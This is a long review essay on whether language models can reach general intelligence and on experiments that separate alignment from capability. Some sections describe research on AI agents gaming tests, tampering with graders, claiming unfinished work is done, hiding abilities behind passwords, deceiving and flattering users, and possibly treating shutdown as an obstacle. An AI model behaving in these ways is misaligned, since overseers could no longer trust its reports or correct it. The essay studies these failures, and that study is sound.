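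He thinks language models lack the ability to arrive at ideas for themselves. A child works out what chairs are largely on her own and then attaches the word "chair" to a concept she already has, while a language model takes its concepts from human text. More text wouldn't supply this ability, because people rarely write down how they think. A mathematician publishes the proof and leaves out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small hunches that ruled them out. He thinks training on tasks doesn't make up for this either, because most of the tasks are short and easy to score, whereas evolution selected for ways of thinking that bring benefits over years.

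Demski agreed that current models were poor at novel work and needed far more data than people, but he didn't think these weaknesses were fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the architecture and going over the data more times, they had reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was if the result was so much worse. Demski replied that he used to believe models of this type couldn't represent human concepts at all and had to memorise many cases where a person learns one rule. If that were true, they couldn't have reached even GPT-2's level on so little data. He wouldn't have expected more from small budgets, but the experiment doesn't show how much further the method would go. He added that larger models tend to learn more from the same data, so some of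 the weakness may just be due to size.

Demski's other answer concerns the invalid proofs that puzzled him in his post on slop. In the debate he guesses that they are mainly an alignment problem, because training pushes a model so hard to give users what they asked for that it stops following the patterns of valid proof, which it knows well. He also mentions that models may be able to handle cases close to what they have read but not extend the ideas to new ones, which would support the case for a new paradigm instead. Training a model to admit when it can't prove something would help to show which explanation is right. If it then produced more valid proofs of new theorems, Demski's guess would look right. If it only said "I don't know" more often, it would be more honest but no better at mathematics.

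At an earlier, live round of the debate, an audience member compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, because each time he finds a plausible fix for one weakness, another appears. Demski was content with the comparison, since researchers trying to improve capability can fail as often as they like and try again, and the models only need to become good enough to take over some of the work of fixing weaknesses. Benson-Tilsen replied that most researchers never have the kind of idea he means and a lucky few have only one, so freeing up researchers' time wouldn't produce ten times as many.

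Much of Benson-Tilsen's case concerns the burden of proof, so it supports being uncertain whether present methods are enough, not concluding that they aren't. He reluctantly predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science independently, or match then-current models with 300 times less training data. Proving theorems that people have already posed, however hard, wouldn't refute the first prediction. The third is the most direct test of how well a system learns.

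### Errors that multiply

According to Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model. LeCun favours systems with a world model, which would simulate actions and pick the one with the best predicted result.

His best-known argument against language models is about compounding error. A model writes one fragment of text after another, each depending on those before it, and an agent acts in the same step-by-step way. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the job. Then the chance of completing *n* steps is

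success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error and any error ruins the task, an agent will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task almost never. A developer could keep lowering the error rate, and the agent would still usually fail at a long enough task.

Now let the agent notice and repair a share *r* of its errors before they do harm. The effective error rate falls to *e*(1 − *r*), and the picture changes a good deal:

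| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. That chance still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, only more slowly, so a weaker form of LeCun's argument holds unless the agent also gets better at repairing errors on longer tasks.

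It also matters whether errors are independent. Suppose the average error rate is still 1% per step, but half the tasks never go wrong, while in the other half each step fails 2% of the time. Without repairs, 100-step tasks now succeed 57% of the time instead of 37%, because more of the errors fall in tasks that would have failed anyway. But clustering can also make failure more likely. If an agent has misunderstood the program it is converting, the misunderstanding that caused an error will probably also keep it from noticing and repairing the error.

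The argument therefore depends on how often an agent repairs its mistakes, and writing one fragment at a time doesn't determine that rate. A compiler that rejects bad code raises it, as does an agent that aims for a working program and not just for passing the tests. The case for a world model is stronger where repair is impossible, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a directory or emails a customer, because the agent has to foresee the consequence. A language model that reasons before acting can make such a forecast in words, but whether its forecasts are good enough is an open question.

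### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a strong agent should generate its own training data by acting and seeing what happens. They say human data is running out in the fields that matter most, and it can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, produced a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* relates the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that systems which learn for themselves with vast computing power beat those built on human insight.

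Silver and Sutton would have agents learn from one continuous stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of many separate conversations. They would also reward a health assistant for the measured effects of its advice, such as changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep, instead of for an expert's rating of the advice. The expert is guessing at those effects, so the assistant can never learn a strategy that the expert underrates. People can still supply the measurement if they report a result, for example by rating a cake after eating it instead of judging the recipe. The agent would use a world model to predict how its advice would affect the user's heart rate, and would correct the model when the prediction was wrong. Language models could still help, for example by simulating outcomes.

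This is not obviously a new paradigm. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation, and they note that coding agents increasingly learn by running code and observing the result. Demski gives a similar account of recent progress in AI in the debate with Benson-Tilsen. A model that imitates people can at best match them, one that learns from human ratings can become as good as people are able to recognise, and one that learns from automatic grading can improve as far as anyone can test. On that account, current methods have already passed the limits of imitation and human ratings wherever a computer can check the answer quickly. Silver and Sutton would add learning from results that take months to arrive. Reinforcement learning had mastered Go and several video games years earlier, but they admit that it never moved from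 closed games to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this type, agrees that powerful AI will look more like what Silver and Sutton describe than like a language model. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he objects to their plan for controlling it. They suggest using a second network to turn the user's wishes into a reward. "Improve my fitness" would become a function of heart rate, sleep and steps, corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction. Byrnes points out that an agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or improve the user's sleep with drugs. Even a perfect reward might not produce the right aims, because the agent plans with a learned estimate of the reward, which can be wrong in situations the agent hasn't encountered.

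When such agents produce a bad result today, their developers switch them off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, until an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle to avoid. He thinks language models are safer in this respect because they learn much of their behaviour from human writing. He expects an agent that learned mainly from its own rewards to be as indifferent to people as a sociopath, unless somebody invents a reward that prevents it. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, so failures of specification would again be a major problem.

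The new systems could still be more capable, and Byrnes's warning is frightening because he expects them to be. In the earlier toy model, learning from experience could raise *a*, the share of tasks an agent is able to do, while lowering *d*, the share of those tasks that it carries out as asked. The paradigm route would then create more alignment work, some of it urgent.

### Knowing how the work is going

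Sutskever and Greenblatt disagree about how deep the problem of learning goes, but both think an agent's sense of how well it is doing matters. Sutskever describes this sense as a value function, an estimate of eventual success that is available before the task is over. Without one, an agent may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score, which training then applies to all of them. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Likewise, an agent that finds after a thousand steps of thought that its approach is hopeless could learn from that immediately. Sutskever thinks that people have a very robust sense of this kind, and that it lets a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn. He doesn't consider a value function the whole answer, because he thinks training could reach the same result without one, only more slowly.

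Greenblatt wants reliable self-verification, meaning that a model can tell good work from bad even when it is under pressure to make its own check come out well. With such a check, the agent that had converted half a program would recognise that the rest still called the old C code. Developers could reward it for passing the check, so work that only looked finished would no longer earn a reward. The agent could also learn from jobs that nobody had graded. This improvement inside existing language models would serve both routes, so supporters of the alignment route should want it too.

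Better self-monitoring would not guarantee honesty, because an agent can know that the conversion is incomplete and report the opposite. Under the definition of misalignment used for Codex in 2021, it would also turn some failures of ability into failures of alignment, because the agent could then tell the difference. Other improvements in learning might make alignment harder. Greenblatt thinks it very plausible that better continual learning will come from extending what models do within their context, perhaps by letting them reason in internal numbers instead of words, and warns that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

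### How long a new paradigm would take

People who think that language models will never become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away. Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten is that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a given time can expect to last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years off. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figure is sixteen. Alexander then gives a 25% chance that the wait will be only three years in the first case and five in the second. He states no formula, but a simple version of the law reproduces these numbers. If *a* years have passed since the last such advance, then

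P(waiting longer than *t* years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

Setting this to one half gives *t* = *a*. Setting it to three quarters gives *t* = *a*/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five years for deep learning.

The estimate relies on a rule of thumb, so it is crude, and it covers the arrival of only one advance, while Benson-Tilsen thinks several ideas are missing. Alexander accepts that the easy discoveries may be gone but expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to make up for it. He also considers the delay between an invention and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists.

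His second argument is that companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while more computing still improves results under the old one. He expects that when it stops doing so, they will try existing proposals, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion. Benson-Tilsen offers a less reassuring analogy. Someone who watched carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight might predict a carriage that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after engineers had invented several new technologies.

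Patel does not expect continual learning to arrive in a single breakthrough. In a later post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares it to learning within the context window, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. If continual learning progresses the same way, early versions would add to existing models' abilities long before any model could learn as well as a person.

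How soon even an early version arrives depends partly on whether Alexander's spare proposals exist. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. But he also thinks researchers can show that a good idea works with little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

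## Experiments that change what a model is trained to aim at

The most direct test of the alignment route would be to train copies of one pretrained model towards different aims and compare what the copies can do. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since at least 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) reported that modest alignment interventions helped larger models more and didn't harm their performance. But most of these experiments used models that answer one question at a time, and few measured whether an agent finished more work.

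### Two early results

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, not to follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. That is a plausible continuation of a web page of writing exercises, but it is useless to someone who wants a story.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 to do what users ask. The model first learned to imitate answers that contractors had written. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the story about the frog.

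Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples of instructions and answers, so part of the gap came from prompts that hadn't set GPT-3 up to answer. GPT-3 could also do some of the tasks it seemed to fail. In one case it responded to a question about code with multiple-choice options, but it answered the same question on about half of its attempts.

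The training also had a cost. Scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning capability lost through alignment training, and worried that it would give people a reason to use less aligned models. They reduced it by having the model continue to practise predicting ordinary text during reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the training maximised

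reward − *β* × (drift from the starting model) + *γ* × (fit to pretraining text)

The alignment tax appeared when *γ* was zero. A suitable positive value reduced the losses on every affected test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though reading comprehension and translation scores stayed somewhat lower. Raising *β* instead, to keep the model closer to its starting point, reduced reward much more and never fully restored the reading scores. This suggests that much of the tax came from catastrophic forgetting rather than a conflict between following instructions and reading comprehension.

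In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that the alignment tax depends on a model's size. They collected people's choices between pairs of responses, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and trained models of up to 52 billion weights on both. After the training, average accuracy across seven tests of language, knowledge and reasoning fell for small models but rose for models with 13 and 52 billion weights, a gain they called an alignment bonus. The main exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Models already specialised in code also got better at writing Python after the same training, presumably because they followed instructions better.

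The bonus in the large models disappeared when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Such examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires, and the alignment training seems to have supplied much the same information. If so, the training mostly let the models use abilities they already had, as we would expect if the alignment route is right. But developers now give almost every commercial model some training of this kind, so those models already have the bonus, and its size in 2022 is weak evidence of how much gain remains.

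Neither experiment tested long agent tasks. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured which of several answers people preferred, and each round of their reinforcement learning ended after a single response. Bai and colleagues added short tests with known answers. A model that writes one paragraph has little opportunity to abandon a job halfway and report it finished. The Anthropic training also aimed at more than intent alignment, since a harmless assistant must sometimes refuse what the user wants. A reward model trained only to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

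### Telling "will not" from "cannot"

Suppose an agent keeps leaving program conversions unfinished. A researcher could fine-tune it on four complete conversions and test it on other programs. Four examples can't teach a model to program, so a sudden improvement would mean it already had most of the ability. A slow improvement over thousands of examples would look more like the model was learning the ability.

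Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, checked this reasoning on models in which they had deliberately hidden a known ability. They trained a capable model with seven billion weights to solve programming problems well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password, and repeated the experiment with mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of bugs.

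For tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Explanations of bugs improved quickly but levelled off below what the model could do with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

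Demonstrations from a mediocre model were less useful. The locked model outperformed its teacher but often stayed far below its own known ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a grader, without high-quality demonstrations. This often recovered most of the model's programming ability but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer for the grader to reward.

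If a model's performance jumps quickly when it is trained on examples, that is good evidence that it already had the ability but wasn't using it. The absence of a jump is much weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, because poor examples produce the same result. This matters for agents because a good demonstration of an eight-hour job is expensive to make, and a developer may have only mediocre ones.

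The planted ability was also unusually easy to unlock. Whether the model used it depended only on a password, whereas a real agent's failure to use what it knows may depend on the situation in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their models specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to unlock. In a toy task, models that had learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it later, though still only a small number.

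### Ten repairs and a test for damage

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic used automated researchers on ten alignment failures. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to apply it to a small open model, and used the scores to choose its next idea. The agent was not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. About three quarters of the methods built their training data from the small model's own outputs.

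These conditions resemble the few-examples test, and the results support the same conclusion. A model that stops deceiving or flattering after half an hour of training, with no better source to imitate, could probably give the honest answer before the training. For deception this is almost true by definition, because the study defines it as saying something the model internally represents as false.

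The evidence on general performance is thinner. Chen and colleagues tested the repaired models on MMLU (broad factual knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). They rejected a method if it caused a clear drop on any of these tests, meaning that the repaired model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's score. A method that caused a small loss could therefore pass, and the researchers did not check for gains. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but Chen and colleagues say more cautiously in the paper that the fixes largely preserved them.

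The reported methods came from a long search that discarded methods that damaged capabilities, so they show that a repair can have little effect on capabilities, but not that a typical one does. Human experts proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. For three of those seven, none of their ideas both passed the capability test and improved all the targeted safety scores.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and that they didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a separate experiment with a model closer to a current agent, they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of its conduct, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is striking for so little data, but the audit measured alignment,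 and nobody has reported whether the repaired model finished more programming jobs.

### Alignment scores that rise with capability

Even a large rise in an alignment score may have nothing to do with alignment training. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the dimension along which the models differed most. It then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation of 100% means that the two ranked the models in the same order, and −100% means that they ranked them in opposite orders.

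| Benchmark | What a high score represents | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

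For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench, which researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, therefore measured capability about as well as most capability tests did. A company could train a larger model without any new work on the model's aims and truthfully report better "alignment" scores. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

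The benchmarks in the bottom two rows measure how a model behaves, while ETHICS measures whether it can identify what is right. In this sample, more capable models scored higher on ETHICS but were also more likely to flatter the user. This is evidence that greater capability doesn't improve conduct by default, at least for flattery. However, the models are old and mostly small, and later models have had a lot of training against flattery.

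A correlation across models can't show whether better aims raised capability, better capability raised the alignment score, or a third factor such as computing power raised both. Experiments that start from one base model avoid most of this problem. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3 models of the same size, so size can't explain the difference. But the preferences that Ouyang and colleagues measured reflect both willingness and skill, since people also prefer answers that are more skillful.

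### Training that rewards cheating

Other researchers instead worsen a model's aims and observe the effects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) began with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and trained it to follow a written constitution whose five rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. Scores on a science test and an instruction-following test fell after the first stage of training but had nearly recovered by the end, so any lasting loss on these short tests was small.

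The retrained model cheated less on single-answer tasks with an obvious loophole, such as writing a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting words like "grateful". But it cheated about as often as before on Impossible-SWEbench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the request, so a model can pass only by cheating. What it had learned about gaming evaluations in conversation did not carry over to its work as a coding agent.

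The researchers then ran reinforcement learning in coding environments with exploitable graders. The original model's rate of cheating on another set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, even when the training kept rewarding them for following it on other prompts. Giving the rules a deeper justification made little difference. If larger models behave the same way, developers can't count on good aims surviving later training with an exploitable grader.

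Training with a careless grader might also change how a model behaves on work the grader never marked. In the experiments of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), only the models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned on other evaluations. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable during training largely prevented this spread. Teaching the same idea through invented documents changed the model's stated beliefs about hacking but did not give the same protection. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, a model learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments but did not become broadly misaligned. The spread therefore doesn't always occur, but where it does, one bad grader could lower *d* (follow-through in the earlier toy model) across many kinds of work.

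*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests how training could give a model the wrong aim without any visible cheating. Suppose the training tasks are so short that a model always does the work it reports. A model that aims to complete tasks will then behave the same as one that aims to claim completion, and the grader will reward both equally. They will differ only when completing a task takes much more effort, as in a job lasting hours. A grader may even rate an honest report of partial coverage below one that claims success. The paper does not test this explanation, though it notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. If the explanation is right, most alignment experiments would miss the failures that matter for agents, because they rely on short tests.

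### Agents before and after

The main gap in the evidence for the alignment route is that few published studies report how often agents succeed before and after a change to what their training rewards. The closest is *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes how Alibaba's Qwen models are trained on programming tasks. In such training, agents can sometimes pass the tests by finding the published fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes the same problem in Xiaomi's own models. For example, preparing a task with the correct fix in place can leave behind files that reveal it.

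The Qwen researchers found that their agent passed the tests in about 60% of its attempts at training tasks. It passed 72% of the time when it retrieved an existing solution, but only 47% of the time when it tampered with the tests, perhaps because it tampered mostly when it was already struggling. Reinforcement learning on these results would strengthen the habit of looking up answers.

The team added two safeguards. One was an AI judge that identified tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them, so the team could remove them. The other was a monitor that watched the steps an agent took and not just its final code. With both in place, results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, changed as follows:

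| | Before | With both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Solved cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total adds the two rates, which assumes that both are shares of the same attempts. If they are, an ordinary leaderboard would have shown the agent's score falling by almost eight points, even though its honest success rate rose by half.

This is the alignment route's best support from an experiment on agents. An agent that stopped cheating solved many more problems properly, which suggests that it could have solved some of them all along. But the result also fits the same-recipe route, because both safeguards are improvements to ordinary reinforcement learning, and practice at honest solutions also teaches programming. In a separate comparison, filtering out bad tasks alone raised scores on two versions of SWE-bench, though not on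 a third. This evidence also comes from a developer reporting on its own models.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same computing power, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for work that an independent audit confirms. Researchers would then compare the copies on long jobs of a kind neither had practised. If the second copy pulled ahead after only a few examples, the result would suggest better aims, while a gradual lead would suggest greater skill.

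*The Verification Horizon* reports one comparison that is partly of this kind. For long programming tasks, an agent checked whole programs against their specifications and chose which ones to train on. With the same amount of training data, its selection worked better than a random one. But examples that meet the specification may teach better technique as well as better aims. The paper also reports that training on signals from users' own feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

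*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares the same agent before and after reinforcement learning in more detail. On tasks that only the trained version solved, it implemented the entire specification and, before editing anything, worked out what had to keep functioning. We would expect this improvement if bad aims were to blame for the half-converted program. But the trained agent also took fewer steps, with the median on one benchmark falling from 150 to 98, so it had not simply learned to keep going for longer. It seems to have become both more thorough and more skilful, and the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

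Agents can also perform much better when they pursue what a user wants beyond the written request. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), agents that did so scored 15.7 to 34.1 points higher on their first submission than agents that followed the instructions literally. But inferring missing requirements was hard, and the strongest models' success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instructions left some out. This comparison shows how much understanding intent affects performance, but it doesn't show that training a model's aims would produce that understanding.

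Agents may also be subject to an alignment tax. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents and found that capable ones could complete the user's task while also obeying irrelevant instructions they came across. Existing remedies made the agents less likely to obey such instructions, but partly by suppressing information they needed for the task. In the toy model, these remedies raise *d* and lower *a* (ability), so an agent could become more faithful to its user but finish less of the work.

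## Experiments that change an agent's memory, architecture or harness

Researchers can also leave an agent's aims alone and change what it remembers, how it learns or what kind of network it runs on. If the agent then succeeds more often, something other than its aims was holding it back. If only an unfamiliar kind of system produces the improvement, that supports the case for a new paradigm. The experiments range from new settings in a harness to models that process no language. Ideas that depart further from today's language models have generally been tested on smaller systems.

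### The same model with a better record of its own work

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves on a grid. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games by the launch in March 2026, while the best language model scored 0.37%.

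The score measures economy as well as success. At launch, ARC Prize took as its reference the second-best of ten people who were new to the game, and scored each level as

level score = (person's actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25% on that level. A total score of 62.7% could mean that the agent failed many levels outright, or that it solved every level with about 26% more actions than the person.

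OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to replace old text with a summary, which it calls compaction. When OpenAI ran Sol that way on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

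In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had already looked for the causes of failure in two earlier models by having coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy for each game. That method can locate a mistake, but OpenAI's rerun showed that the mistakes became rarer after a change.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, under both conditions. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own context management, which for Astra means saved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

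| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's harness produced better results and cost less to run. At high effort, the run cost $18,817 with it and $40,705 with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with the maximum in the Standard one. Extra thinking probably helps most when a model has to work out the game again at every turn. The score rose by more than 60 points even at the lowest setting, where there was presumably little private reasoning to save, so compaction and a fuller history may have mattered more than the saved reasoning.

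The two columns used the same weights, so better aims can't explain the difference. Memory limited Astra in the sense defined earlier, because changing it alone raised success. But the change was two settings that OpenAI already used in its products, which fits the same-recipe route better than the paradigm route. The model also mattered a great deal. With the neutral harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With saved reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the public games, while Astra came close to the maximum score. A good record seems to help more when the model can use it well.

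Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaints that the high score depends on heavy prompt optimisation. But the two settings are general, and OpenAI recommends them to anyone who builds on its models. The complaint applies better to harnesses that people design for the games. Before launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a handmade harness on a game the harness's designers knew, and 0% on one they didn't. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its own software, against 30.16% in the official test. Extra machinery doesn't always help, and in an ARC Prize competition for open-source entries, one winning program had its best run with all of its extra machinery switched off.

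Astra's efficiency is harder to reconcile with the view that language models learn too slowly. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. So a language model can learn from very little experience, at least in a small world with fixed rules. But its record of one game may not make it better at a job six months later. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games have closed goals and behave the same way every time.

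### Lessons from earlier jobs

An agent can keep information from one job to the next if the harness stores it outside the context window. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within a session, learning through an external store, and learning that changes the system's parameters. Products already widely use the first two, while changing parameters after release is still mostly a subject of research.

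Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* uses invented shop data to show how an agent can store a correction and reuse it. A user asks how many orders the shop had in 2025, and the agent answers 11,450. The agent has mistakenly included test orders, and the right number is 10,891. The user complains only that the count looks too high. A language model reads the complaint and the agent's database query, identifies test orders as a possible cause, and drafts a question about whether to exclude them. Someone who knows the data confirms that they should be excluded, and the system stores that rule. When a different user asks about the first half of 2026, the agent retrieves the rule and correctly answers 5,451. Without the rule, it answers 5,734.

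Snowflake, a data company that sells the components, then tested the agent on 33 new questions with and without its memory, and each of the three rules it had stored helped with some of them. This is useful, but the agent was remembering facts a person had supplied rather than getting better at the job. The demonstration also started with an agent that lacked exactly three such facts.

*ReasoningBank* (2025), a paper from Google researchers and colleagues, describes an agent that builds its memory without human help. After each task, the agent judges whether it succeeded and stores a few general lessons from the attempt. Before the next task, the harness retrieves the lessons that look most relevant. The agent also records lessons from failures, such as to check every page of search results before concluding that an item doesn't exist. On WebArena, a test of tasks on copies of real websites,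 this raised success by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points with three language models. The models were among the best of early 2025 and the tasks were realistic, so the result is closer to ordinary agent work than most experiments on memory. However, the gain was modest, and the method depends on the agent judging its own work correctly. An agent that mistakes a half-converted program for a finished one would store the wrong lesson and apply it again.

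A store also lets one model use what another has learned. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents write manuals for the games they play. A GPT-5.6 agent eventually won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 with GPT-5.6's manuals, slightly above the project's human baseline of 95.4. This shows that a model can use knowledge written down by another company's model, but a manual for a game is close to a list of answers, and following a manual is much easier than writing one.

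In the same table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 in a run without stored notes and 94.81 in one of the runs with them, according to Agno, the company behind the project. The harness therefore accounted for most of the score without any lessons from the manuals. Agno also warns that the private games are harder than the public ones and different from them.

### Weights that change after release

Updating an agent's weights could improve it more than notes can, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that problem is and one way to reduce it. The experiment used a language model in which one layer is a very large table of entries, only a few of which are activated by each word the model reads.

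Suppose the new fact is that a firm's error code 17 means a full disk. The training program runs this fact through the model and counts how often it activates each entry. The program then selects the entries that the fact activates often but ordinary text activates rarely. It freezes the rest of the model and adjusts these entries until the model predicts the fact correctly. Most knowledge about other subjects is stored in entries that the update doesn't change.

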